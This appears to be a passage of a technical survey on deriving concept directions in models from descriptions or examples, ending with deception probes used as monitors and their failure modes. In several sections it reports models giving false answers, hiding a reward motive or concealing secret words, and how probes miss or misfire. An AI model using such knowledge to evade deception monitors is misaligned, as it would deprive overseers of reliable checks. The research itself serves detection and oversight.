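The text vectors worked well for broad categories. Moayeri and colleagues used them with vision models trained without labels to sort photos into 17 groups, such as insects and carnivores, and accuracy reached 85%. They also tested 28 attributes that human annotators had labelled in the RIVAL10 photo set. The text vectors detected these attributes in a ResNet-50 with an AUROC of 0.8.

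*LG-CAV* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) fits a separate vector for each concept instead of using one matrix for all of them. CLIP first scores about 1,000 unlabelled images against a description of the concept. Training then adjusts a vector in the vision model until its cosines with the same images match CLIP's scores. Cosines in the two models cover different ranges, so the method rescales CLIP's scores to the mean and spread typical of the vision model. Without this step, the method did worse than ordinary CAVs.

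Huang and colleagues tested three kinds of vector on 468 visual concepts in nine vision models. They used each vector to classify whether a photo showed the concept and measured how often the result was correct. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Vector | Source for each concept | Average accuracy | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CAV | 10 positive and 10 negative images | 69.2% | 65.4–72.7% |
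| Text-to-Concept | Text | 70.4% | 66.3–74.2% |
| LG-CAV | Text and the same 20 images | 74.6% | 70.1–79.1% |

Text alone did slightly better than 20 labelled images in all nine models. But 20 images is very few, and the paper shows that ordinary CAVs improve with more. LG-CAV used both the text and the labelled images in this test, so its higher accuracy shows the value of combining them.

The researchers also measured how closely each vector points in the direction that raises the score of a related class. In a ResNet-18, the cosine similarity was 0.06 for ordinary CAVs, 0.09 for Text-to-Concept and 0.25 for LG-CAV. This test favours text, because the researchers used a language model to identify related concepts and classes by comparing their names.

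In another experiment, Huang and colleagues trained LG-CAVs for 40 concepts without labelled images. They took the 50 photos that CLIP matched most closely with each description and checked how many were among the vector's top 100. On average, 73 to 86% were, compared with about 5% for random vectors. This confirms that the vectors reproduce CLIP's matches, which could be wrong.

### When CLIP detects the usual context

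In *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) later tested whether CLIP's scores depend on the concept being visible. They chose concepts that are parts of things, such as a bird's tail or a building's columns. For each part, they compared photos of a class that usually has it, with the part visible; photos of the same class, with the part not visible; and photos of a class that never has it.

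| Photos | Part visible | Same class, part not visible | Class without the part | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monuments (MonumAI) | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| Birds (CUB) | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| Objects and animals (ImageNet) | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

The first three columns of numbers are average CLIP scores, apparently cosines multiplied by 100. The failure rate is how often a set of photos without the part scored higher on average than a set with it. Guessing would fail 50% of the time, so CLIP was no better than chance on birds and only a little better on the other two.

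If the spread of scores given in the paper is across individual photos, and the scores are roughly normal, we can estimate AUROCs from the table. CLIP would distinguish photos with the part from photos of a different class with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.96. Within a class, the AUROC would be only 0.50 to 0.53. The text "tail" therefore seems to detect animals that usually have tails, whether or not a tail is visible.

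One likely reason is that captions seldom mention what a photo leaves out. A photo of a bird with its tail hidden behind a branch will probably have the caption "a bird on a branch", like many photos in which the tail is visible.

Kazmierczak and colleagues did not test Text2Concept or LG-CAV, but both methods rely on CLIP to define the concept, so this result makes their earlier accuracy figures harder to interpret. In RIVAL10, a linear classifier given only the human attribute labels identifies a photo's class 94.5% of the time. Attributes and classes are so closely linked that a vector that responds only to the class could detect many attributes fairly well.

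Labelled images can have the same flaw if every positive example is a bird and every negative one is a car. But a researcher who notices this can add birds with hidden tails to the negative set. With text, the researcher can only reword the description and hope that CLIP learned the distinction.

### Steering across text and images

CLIP only scores images and text, but the October 2026 steering experiments by Zeng and colleagues used models that generate both: UniAR (8 billion parameters), Emu3.5 (34 billion) and Liquid (7 billion).

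The researchers chose eight concepts, each with two opposite ends, and built 100 pairs of sentences and 100 pairs of images for each concept. The sentences in a pair differ only in their final words, as in "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", and the researchers recorded the activation at the last token. For images, they generated a neutral picture and used an editing model to change it towards each end, for example by altering only a person's expression. They then averaged the activations over the whole image. For both text and images, they computed the concept's vector by subtracting the mean activation for one end from the mean for the other.

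Comparing text with images of the same concept comes close to comparing a word with examples. The text vector is based on activations at the concept word, while the image vector is based on pictures that show the concept. The vectors also differ in modality and in how the researchers averaged the tokens, so a low cosine similarity between them could have several causes.

UniAR's recovery in the middle layers averages 84% on images and 74% on text, and the table breaks these averages down by concept. A recovery of 100% means the transferred vector steers as well as one built in the output's own modality.

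| Concept | Text vector on images | Image vector on text | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue or red | 100% | 47% | 0.60 |
| Sad or happy | 105% | 99% | 0.47 |
| Young or old | 129% | 74% | 0.31 |
| Clean or dirty | 94% | 92% | 0.20 |
| Peaceful or chaotic | 77% | 90% | 0.14 |
| Far or near | 85% | 96% | 0.03 |
| Small or large | 73% | 18% | −0.02 |
| Left or right | 7% | Not measured | −0.02 |

The average for images includes the concept of left and right, but the average for text does not. Without that concept, the average for images is 95%, so text vectors transferred considerably better than image vectors.

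The researchers left out the second figure for left and right because UniAR's own text vector for the concept barely steered text. The failure is therefore weak evidence that text and images represent the concept differently. Image generators often handle spatial relations badly, and averaging over an entire image may discard much of the information about the subject's position.

Size is more puzzling, because its text vector steers images well but its image vector steers text poorly. Across all three models and three ranges of layers, recovery averaged 112% on images and 32% on text. One possible explanation is that the image vectors for size and distance may both partly measure how much of the picture the subject fills. The researchers' editing instructions described a small object as "taking up just a small part of the scene" and a distant one as a subject that "occupies only a tiny part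 of the frame". The words "large" and "nearby" do not mix the two concepts in this way. Measuring the cosine between the two image vectors would be a simple check.

### Cosine and transfer

Noise cannot explain the low cosines in UniAR, since vectors built from separate halves of the pairs had cosines of 0.91 or higher with each other. The chance level is about 0.02, so the text and image vectors are related for the first five concepts in the table and barely related or unrelated for the last three.

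In UniAR, concepts with higher cosines tended to transfer better from text to images, with a rank correlation of 0.76, but the correlation for transfer from images to text was only 0.17. The other two models showed the reverse, with correlations of 0.47 and 0.69 from images to text and slightly negative ones from text to images. Zeng and colleagues point out that the correlation appears where the vector in the denominator of the recovery ratio steers well, which makes the ratio more reliable. Each correlation is based on 21 points, but these come from only seven concepts measured at three depths, so the evidence is weaker than 21 independent points would provide.

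A text vector can transfer to images without having a high cosine with the image vector, as the vectors for distance (near versus far) show. The researchers steered UniAR's images with text vectors up to a length of 15 and image vectors up to a length of 10. At full strength, the text vector for colour adds 15 × 0.60 = 9 along the image vector, almost as much as the image vector's own 10. The text vector for distance adds only 15 × 0.03 ≈ 0.5, but it still recovers 85% of the effect. It must work mainly through some other direction that also makes objects look nearer.

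Text vectors for most concepts also steered images in Emu3.5 and Liquid, although colour was the only concept with a cosine above 0.1 in their middle layers (0.19 and 0.36). UniAR's cosines may be higher because its image tokens come from an encoder already aligned with language, while the other two models use tokens designed to reconstruct pixels.

Averaging the text and image vectors did not steer UniAR's text measurably better than using the text vector alone, given the noise in the judge model's ratings. In the experiments with instructions and demonstrations, however, combining the two often helped.

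### Matches in early layers

In January 2026, Wybitul and colleagues reported that text and images can match from the first layer of Gemma 3 4B. They took a word vector, such as the one for "Jupiter", and used gradient descent to create an image whose activations at the same layer pointed in the same direction. Because the word vectors have a text baseline subtracted, they also subtracted the activations of a plain grey picture from those of the image. They then asked GPT-5 what the image showed.

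If the word's vector had nothing in common with the model's representation of pictures, the result should look like noise. But when the vectors came from layer 1, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals, about 70% of the seasons, half of the activities and 30% of the celebrations. Earlier studies had found matches between text and images mainly in middle and late layers.

The questions put to GPT-5 named the category, as in "What animal is in the image?", which made the task easier. There are only four seasons, for example, so a random guess would be right 25% of the time. Without the category, only animals were reliably recognisable. Some of the images also contained the concept's name as written text, so the match may be between a word and a picture of that word. The researchers did not count how many images had this problem.

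Recognition fell close to zero at layers 15 and 20 and partly recovered in later layers. A separate test with photographs of fruit produced a similar pattern. In early and late layers, the vector for "apple" was closer to photos of apples than to photos of oranges. In the middle layers, the vectors for both fruits were closer to random noise than to any of the photos. InternVL 3 8B, another vision-language model, showed no such drop, so the problem may be specific to Gemma. A failed image also doesn't prove that text and images disagree, since the search may have missed a good one.

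### Which kinds of concept match

Moods and overall appearance match best between text and images. Among Zeng and colleagues' concepts, emotion had the most even recovery, averaging 95% in both directions, and Wybitul and colleagues' early-layer images of emotions were recognisable 30 to 60% of the time. Colour had the highest cosine similarity in all three of Zeng and colleagues' models. Captions often name these qualities, and a picture can show them without depending on the position of one small detail.

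Text and images match less well for parts and positions. CLIP's text embeddings mostly don't capture whether a part is visible, and the vectors for left and right barely transfer. A vector that raises or lowers the camera in images had almost no effect on the text UniAR generated. Wybitul and colleagues got almost no recognisable images for famous people or nationalities. A person's name gives little indication of their appearance, so the model would have to learn each face separately.

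These studies do not cover concepts like deception, which have no typical appearance. The nearest case is formality, for which Zeng and colleagues built a vector only from pairs of sentences such as "I need to go" and "I gotta go". Adding it while UniAR generated images put people in suits and changed shoes to dress shoes. The sentences did not mention clothes, so the vector must include associations that the model learned elsewhere. A similar English-to-French vector added mansard roofs and vintage cars. If such vectors also respond to these associations when used as detectors, a monitor for formal language could react to a casual message that describes a man in a suit.

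## Finding out why two directions differ

The word-derived and example-derived directions for a concept may differ only because the team built them in different ways. To find out, the team can change one thing at a time, rebuild the directions and check whether their cosine similarity rises. The table starts with the easiest tests, which reuse the same texts.

| Possible cause | Test | Result if this is the cause |
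|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | Correct the cosine for noise, then add examples | The corrected cosine is near 1, and the raw one rises as examples accumulate |
| A different estimator | Recompute the example direction as a difference in means | The cosine rises |
| A different layer or token position | Record both directions at the same layer and token | The cosine rises |
| Leaked vocabulary | Mask the words that best separate the examples, then rebuild | The example direction moves clearly |
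| Prompt format | Put the word and the examples in the same template | The cosine rises |
| A different opposite | Subtract the same negative examples from both | The cosine rises |
| Several subtypes | Build a direction for each subtype, then weight the subtypes equally | The subtype directions differ, and reweighting changes the cosine |
| The model groups cases differently from people | Score cases where people's labels and the model's answers conflict | The word direction follows the model's answers, and the example direction follows the labels |

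The team learns something about the concept or the model only when the cause is subtypes or a different grouping of cases. The other six causes come from how the team built the directions. Several causes can act together, so the team should keep each correction in place and continue until the cosine reaches its ceiling. But a team that tries many combinations and keeps the highest cosine will find some agreement by luck. It should check that the word direction hasn't also moved closer to the example directions for other concepts, such as rudeness.

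### Differences in how the team built the directions

Token position can strongly affect a direction. For each of 36 behaviours, Braun built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, which differed in whether they contained an instruction, five solved examples or the answer. The cosine between two vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, depending on which kinds of prompt he compared. He suggests that prompts with and without the answer give different vectors partly because the model computes different things before and after it writes an answer. A team should therefore take both directions from the same token position before concluding that the format makes them differ.

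Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* that the best layer for steering varied by concept. A team that compares its directions at only one layer may choose a layer where the model represents the concept poorly.

Leaked vocabulary can raise or lower the cosine. If most of the deceptive transcripts contain the word "discount", the example direction will partly represent discounts, and masking that word should bring the example direction closer to the direction for "deception". If the transcripts often contain the word "lie", the two directions may be similar mainly because of that word, in which case masking it will lower the cosine.

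A change of opposite is easier to trace. Suppose a team builds two directions from the same positive examples, one with honest transcripts as negatives and one with unrelated text. Subtracting one direction from the other gives

(μ₊ − μ_honest) − (μ₊ − μ_unrelated) = μ_unrelated − μ_honest.

The positive examples cancel, so the team can examine exactly what the change of opposite added.

### A concept with two subtypes

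Suppose deception has two subtypes, lies and misleading omissions. Let a be the direction from honest text to lies and b the direction from honest text to omissions, and suppose both have length 1 and are perpendicular. A difference in means weights each subtype by its share of the positive examples, so if 90% of them are lies, the example direction is 0.9a + 0.1b. Suppose the word "deception" gives the two subtypes equal weight, 0.5a + 0.5b. The cosine is then

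(0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) / (√0.82 × √0.5) ≈ 0.78.

The two directions treat omissions very differently, even though most researchers would consider this level of agreement good. We can see the difference by rescaling both directions to length 1 and projecting a pure case of each subtype onto both.

| Case | Score on the example direction | Score on the word direction |
|---|---|---|
| Pure lie (a) | 0.99 | 0.71 |
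| Pure omission (b) | 0.11 | 0.71 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the word direction catches both cases, while the example direction misses the omission. The usual checks would not reveal this. Split-half agreement can be high because random halves of the examples each contain about 90% lies. AUROC can also be high on a test set with the same mix. If the example direction ranked every lie above every honest case but ranked omissions no better than chance, its AUROC would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

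Equal weighting also has a drawback. With k perpendicular subtypes, a direction that weights them equally gives each pure case a score of only 1/√k, or 0.32 for ten subtypes. Each subtype therefore becomes harder to tell from noise as the direction covers more of them.

The choice of estimator can change how much a rare subtype contributes to the direction. A linear discriminant gives less weight to directions in which members of the same class vary, and here the deceptive class varies along a − b, the line between lies and omissions. Suppose the two classes are the same size and, apart from this variation, activations have a variance of 0.01 in every direction. The discriminant from the same 90/10 examples is proportional to 0.54a + 0.46b, which gives a pure omission a score of 0.65. If the background variance is 1, the score falls to 0.15, close to that of the difference in means. A difference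 between the directions from two estimators can therefore be a sign of subtypes.

To test for subtypes, the team can sort its deceptive transcripts into lies and omissions and build a direction for each. It should use separate honest transcripts for the two, because errors in a shared honest average would make the directions look more alike than they are. If each direction stays nearly the same when rebuilt from either half of its examples, but the two have a low cosine with each other, the model represents lies and omissions differently. The team can then rebuild the example direction with the two subtypes weighted equally. Here, that raises its cosine with the word direction from 0.78 to 1.

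### Whether individual examples point the same way

A team that does not know which subtypes to look for can start with the individual examples. If the examples come in matched pairs, the difference in means is the average of the differences within each pair. When those differences point in very different directions, their average may represent few of them well.

Braun measured this agreement as the average cosine between each pair's difference and the overall vector, using 250 pairs for each behaviour. He then steered Llama 2-7B-Chat on 500 other questions. Behaviours with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering made the intended answer less likely. This happened on about a third of the questions across all behaviours, on 10 to 23% for the six most steerable behaviours, and on about half for the six least steerable.

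Averaging shortens vectors that point in different directions, so the lengths show how much the pairs' differences vary in direction. For the most steerable behaviours, a typical pair's difference was about twice as long as the average vector, and for the least steerable it was more than four times as long. If all the differences for a behaviour were equally long, their average cosine with the average vector would be about 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours and less than 0.25 for the least steerable. So even for the most steerable behaviours, a typical difference points about 60 degrees away from the average vector.

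None of the seven kinds of prompt Braun tested was consistently the best, and a behaviour that was hard to steer with one kind was usually hard to steer with the others. He concludes that one fixed direction is a poor approximation of some behaviours.

However, low agreement does not prove that a concept has subtypes, because each pair's difference also contains details of its own question, which can scatter the differences even if the concept has a single direction. Poor steering doesn't prove this either, because the model may represent a concept clearly but in a form that has little effect on its output. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measured how easily information about 24 families of concepts could be read through the model's output weights. This measure predicted the best steering effect with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. In Llama 8B, steering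 towards a continent raised the probability of the intended answer by up to 77 percentage points, but for concepts related to odd and even numbers the effect was typically below 1 point.

### Concept granularity

Robertson and colleagues propose a measure that separates two sources of disagreement. Starting from a written definition of a concept, such as "apathetic", they had GPT-5 write five pairs of opposing prompts and 100 questions. Combining every pair with every question gives 500 difference vectors. If γ is the average cosine between differences that share a question, and A is the average cosine between all the differences, then

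granularity = γ / A.

Suppose two concepts both have an A of 0.30. The first also has a γ of 0.30, so the five prompt pairs disagree as much on one question as they do across questions. Its granularity is 1, and better prompts might help. The second has a γ of 0.60, so the prompt pairs agree fairly well on each question, but the direction they agree on changes from question to question. Its granularity is 2, and most of the disagreement would remain even with better prompts.

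The researchers measured granularity for 20 concepts in three models, then searched for the best layer and strength for steering, using a judge model to score the results. In Gemma 3 27B, concepts with higher granularity had lower best scores, with a rank correlation of −0.46. In Llama 3.3 70B, the search took more attempts to get within 5% of the best score for concepts with higher granularity, with a correlation of 0.37. Both correlations are moderate, and the researchers seem to have treated three searches per concept as independent when calculating p-values, so the evidence is weaker than the reported p-values indicate.

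They also tried to remove avoidable disagreement by grouping inconsistent prompts before averaging and rescaling the differences to equal length. This helped mainly with low-granularity concepts, as we would expect if high granularity reflects something that better averaging cannot fix.

High granularity could mean that a concept has subtypes, but it could also come from the questions' subject matter. A question about taxes may add something about taxes to all five of its differences, which raises γ for reasons unrelated to the concept. To tell these two explanations apart, a team could group questions with similar directions and build a detector from each group. If the groups reflect subtypes, each detector should miss cases from the other groups, even when all the cases are about the same topic.

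### Splitting a mean difference into parts

If a difference in means combines several directions, it may be possible to recover them. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) attempt this in *Disentangling Steering Vectors* with a small sparse autoencoder. They match each token's activation in the positive texts with the most similar activation from the negative texts and take the difference. The autoencoder then breaks each difference into a few learned directions. In the example with two subtypes, it would ideally use only a for lies and only b for omissions.

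The researchers steer the model with each direction and have a language model describe how the answers change. Other language models then select the directions whose descriptions are distinct and relevant and match the directions' effects. In one test, an "unsafe" vector made by comparing unsafe answers with safe ones included components related to refusing requests. Removing these components changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. An "unsafe" detector that used the whole vector would have partly measured refusal.

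This is good evidence that a mean difference can contain separable parts, but the parts need not match the concept's real subtypes. An autoencoder will divide a continuous range, such as mild to severe harm, into pieces if that helps it approximate the data. The final selection also favours parts that a language model can describe, so it may leave out a subtype that the model uses but that has no obvious name.

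### When the model groups cases differently from people

After every other correction, two directions may still differ because the model's boundary for a concept differs from people's. Logical validity is a good test because it has an exact definition. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the premises are true. For example, "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; therefore some dogs are cats" is valid, provided that canines exist, even though its conclusion is false.

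*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) tested ten models on 1,280 arguments of this form. Half had plausible (here, true) conclusions and half had implausible ones. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-32B judged validity correctly when answering without written reasoning.

| Argument | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
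|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100% | 61% |
| Invalid | 68% | 98% |

The model was nearly always right when validity and plausibility pointed to the same answer, and often wrong when they conflicted. People show a similar bias. If a team built one direction from a logician's labels and another from this model's answers, the two sets of labels would differ on about 18% of the arguments, almost all of them ones where validity and plausibility conflict.

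The researchers built a validity direction from the activations just before the model called an argument valid or invalid, and a plausibility direction from those just before it called a statement true or false. In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the average cosine between the two was about 0.5 to 0.64 at the layers where steering worked. The validity direction's cosines with two control directions, for harmlessness and for whether one category contains another, were between −0.17 and 0.13. Adding the plausibility direction at some late layers changed most of the models' judgements about validity, and adding the validity direction had the same effect on their judgements about truth. Across models and prompts, the bias tended to be stronger when the two directions were closer.

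Some of this overlap could come from how Bertolazzi and colleagues sorted the arguments. They used the models' own answers, and Qwen2.5-32B called arguments valid more often when their conclusions were plausible. The accuracies in the table imply that about 70% of the arguments it called valid had plausible conclusions, compared with about 35% of those it called invalid. The validity direction would therefore contain some plausibility even if the model represented the two concepts separately.

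Written reasoning cut Qwen3-14B's gap in accuracy between matching and conflicting cases from 21 percentage points to 1, so its labels became almost independent of plausibility. But across the ten models, the directions were about as close with written reasoning as without it. Biased labels therefore cannot account for all of the overlap between the directions.

Another possible explanation is that both directions partly represent an approving answer that the model is about to give, since "valid" and "true" both approve a statement. This is harder to rule out because the control concepts don't test it. Neither "harmless" nor the name of a category relation approves a statement in the same way. A team could ask half of the questions in reverse, such as "Is this argument invalid?", so that valid arguments no longer always call for an approving answer.

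An intervention gives more direct evidence that the models confuse the two tasks. The researchers subtracted the average activation on all the plausibility questions from the average on all the validity questions, regardless of how the model answered. Adding 1.5 times this vector at one layer of Qwen2.5-32B cut the gap between matching and conflicting cases from 35 percentage points to 7. Overall accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%, so the model made its mistakes more evenly across the four kinds of argument.

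The researchers suspect the confusion comes from training data, because most valid arguments people write also have true premises. If so, other concepts that usually occur together could overlap in the same way.

### Teaching the model a new word from examples

A team can also ask the model what the examples have in common. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, add a new word to a model's vocabulary and train only that word's input vector. Each training request ends with "Give me a [new word] answer". Training makes the model more likely to give an answer that shows the concept and less likely to give its usual one. The researchers then ask the model for synonyms for the word or a description of it.

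To check a description, they replaced the new word in the request with the description and saw whether the model behaved the same way. They tested seven simple concepts on Gemma 3 4B, with 2,100 training examples for each. In the table, 0% is the model's usual behaviour and 100% is the level in the training examples.

| Concept | New word | Paragraph description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
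| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The paragraph descriptions usually worked well, but they weren't purely Gemma's own account of the word. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote them from Gemma's answers to twelve questions, and those answers could demonstrate the concept as well as describe it. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with "like", because Gemma's answers used the word more often. Even with that help, the description for "like" reproduced only a third of the effect.

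The wrong-answer description had the opposite problem. It was an instruction to reply with a random word or string of characters, leave sentences unfinished and make spelling mistakes. The resulting replies scored even higher for wrongness than the training examples. Gibberish is not a correct answer, but a team that wanted to detect plausible false answers would have got a direction for the wrong concept, even though the description passed the test.

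A description can also mislead because training has to start from an existing word's vector, and Gemma's synonyms for the trained word may partly describe that starting word. For both flattery and frequent use of "like", training started from "single". The synonyms included "unrivaled" and "unique" for flattery, and "solitary" and "lone" for "like". For short answers, training started from "accurate", and the synonyms included "exact" and "precise". Repeating the training from several unrelated words would show which parts of a description come from the examples.

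Some strange synonyms work. In an early experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word trained on single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average answer length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's median from 37 sentences to 4. A reader who judged the synonym by its ordinary meaning would have rejected it. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of this research, says it is still unknown under what conditions models can describe what they have learned.

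### Decoding a direction into text

A new word shows what the model learns from the examples, but the direction in the team's monitor may represent something else. Natural language autoencoders, introduced by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translate activations into text. They use two language models. One receives an activation h and writes a description z, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the average of

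‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the reconstruction. Both models first learn from summaries in which Claude guesses what a model might represent at a given point in a text. After full training, the autoencoders for three Claude models recovered 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

Researchers can also use the second model to test descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number under a system prompt that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward, but the decoded descriptions did mention it. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, reconstructed activations from both versions and subtracted one from the other. Steering with the difference produced odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did, so the description had captured something that affected the model's choice.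 In another test, they edited a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", which worked about half the time.

These autoencoders learn from single activations, whereas a concept direction is a difference between averages. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested whether the autoencoders can also decode combinations of activations, in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. For analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen", they added the activations for "king" and "woman" and subtracted the one for "man". In four models, 80 to 87% of the descriptions contained the fourth word (here, "queen"), and almost none contained the subtracted word.

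Adding two activations and subtracting a third keeps the large component that all activations share, while a difference in means removes it, so a direction is less like the autoencoder's training data than these combinations are. Decoding a difference can still work. The researchers also subtracted a model's activations from those of a version trained to hide a secret word, and the decoded descriptions revealed the word for most of these models.

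Many details in these descriptions are false, however. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's claims about a text were right 64% of the time for its theme, 28% for the people and things in it, and 24% for finer details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise looking for themes and for claims that recur at neighbouring tokens. They could check only claims about the text, and claims about what the model is thinking may be more reliable or less.

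Good reconstruction does not guarantee a true description either. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, the first starting from Claude's normal summaries and the second from summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements. The first recovered 70% of the variance and the second 68%. Yet Claude Opus 4.8 judged 99.3% of the second autoencoder's claims about new texts to be false. The share of true claims from the first autoencoder also fell during training, from 21% to 7.6%.

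The false summaries usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may explain much of this result. An autoencoder trained only on the part of the summary about the last word recovered 67% of the variance. The false statements could also carry information if they vary with the text in a consistent way. The experiment used one small model and a fifth of the usual training data, so the size of the effect could differ in larger models.

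Feldhus and Kopf (2025) survey methods for describing parts of language models in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* and find a growing demand for stricter causal tests. For a monitor, testing the direction on new cases is at least as useful. If the decoded text suggests that an example-derived deception direction represents sales talk, the team can score honest sales calls and deceptive messages that sell nothing. High scores for the honest calls and low scores for the deceptive messages would confirm that the direction represents sales talk.

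## Choosing a definition for monitoring, with deception as the test case

A team can test every possible cause of disagreement between two deception directions and still find that they flag different transcripts. Choosing between them is easier if the team separates deciding what counts as deception, which takes a written definition, from detecting it, which takes evidence from cases.

Role-play shows why a detector cannot choose a team's definition of deception. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) asked a model to complete sentences as a medieval peasant and labelled its answers honest, because an ignorant character is not trying to mislead anyone. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) gave models roles such as a medieval physician and labelled the false answers lies, because users see the same falsehood whatever the model's reason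 for producing it. A detector that flags both kinds of answer is correct only by the second standard, and the model's activations cannot show which standard the team should want.

### Arguments for the description and for the examples

A description defines a concept's boundary, even for cases nobody has collected, and people can read it and object to it. Labelled examples contain incidental features, such as the sales calls, and for deception the labels are also doubtful. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently call deceptive or honest. *Did you lie?* (2026) adds that models trained to conceal something may not hold the beliefs they are supposedly lying about.

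A description can't detect anything until someone turns it into a direction, and only testing on cases can show whether that direction finds what the words describe. The words can also be hard to apply. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) sets out to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that a model believes are false, so it has to define when a model believes something. It infers belief from clear evidence earlier in the conversation, from the answer the model gives once any pressure to lie is gone, or from training that the model could only have done well on by learning the fact.

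Examples are useful because they start from the behaviour the team wants to catch, including features nobody thought to describe, and because the team can measure success on new examples. But any finite set of examples fits many definitions, and collecting more of the same kind does not help. The team needs cases that separate deception from whatever usually accompanies it, and it needs a definition of deception to identify them.

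The importance of this reply depends on whether detectors actually track the wrong variable, and deception probes are the best test of that.

### How Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their probes

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) built the probes that most later studies test, in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the main recipe. The researchers present a true statement, such as one about the blue whale, as the model's own words. They do this twice, once after telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and once after telling it to pretend to be a deceptive one. They record the activation at each token of the statement except the last five, so the training data include "The blue whale is the" but not the end of the sentence. They then train a logistic regression to predict from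 these activations which instruction preceded the statement.

Both classes contain the same statements, so the label comes entirely from the words of the instruction. The probe is therefore a word-derived direction, although its estimator is more often used with labelled examples.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced the probe at layer 22 of Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of 1,000 ordinary requests. On stories in which a character has a reason to lie, the probe had an AUROC of 0.963 and caught 86.7% of the deceptive answers.

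Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also trained a probe on role-play stories of that kind, which is closer to a direction built from examples. A third probe is the difference between the activations for "Yes" and "No" as answers to a single question, "Are you being deceptive?" Von Klinski and colleagues ran all three on the same tests in Llama 3.3 70B, along with probes from other teams. The table gives the AUROCs.

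| Probe | Source of the contrast | Each answer under its own prompt | Both answers under the role-play prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question | "Yes" or "No" | 0.196 | 0.655 |
| Instruction pairs | Instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Role-play stories | Honest and deceptive answers | 0.941 | 0.819 |
| DolusChat | Honest and deceptive answers to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 |

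In the first test, true answers follow the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and false ones follow a role such as a conspiracy theorist, so a probe can succeed by recognising the prompt. The second test removes this clue by placing both true and false answers after the role. The instruction probe then falls below chance, while the two probes trained on honest and deceptive answers perform much better.

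The results in the table favour examples, but the probes also differ in their training texts and in the tokens they use. An older probe, built using principal components and instructions that ask for "untruthful" instead of "dishonest" statements, scored 0.824 on the second test. So instructions can work too, and the estimator may explain part of the gap.

### False alarms on sarcasm, recital and translation

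Gupta and colleagues tested the instruction and role-play probes on text that sounds deceptive although the model is not trying to fool anyone. In the recital test, an actor rehearses the line "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week." In the translation test, the model translates an employee's false excuse into Spanish. Gupta and colleagues labelled every answer as honest, so every flag is a false alarm.

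| Task | Instruction probe | Role-play probe |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, "wrong answers only" and recital | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| Translation, paraphrase and speaking as an alien | Below 36% | Below 36% |
| Speaking as a medieval peasant | 4% | 96% |

The recital and the translation both contain a false excuse, so the excuse alone cannot explain the difference. Comments about the task may dilute the score, which the researchers average over all tokens. The sample translation and paraphrase include such comments, whereas the actor's answer contains only the lie. The low rate for aliens may have a simpler cause, since the alien in their sample answer correctly names Russia as the largest country.

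These rates also depend on what counts as deception, so a team that quotes a false-alarm rate for a deception probe needs to state its definition. Under von Klinski and colleagues' standard, a peasant's false claim is a lie, so the role-play probe would be detecting most of these lies and the instruction probe would be missing them. The same applies to the game of wrong answers.

### When the labels match two variables

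*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that examples can completely fail to identify a concept. The model plays a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model is supposed to tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it gave rivals a false answer on every test trial, then fitted a truth probe using only conversations with allies.

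In those conversations, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same. A probe for the truth and a probe for the expected answer therefore have the same inputs and labels, and training gives the same direction for both. With rivals the two variables are opposites, so the probe's scores must satisfy

AUROC for the truth + AUROC for the expected answer = 1.

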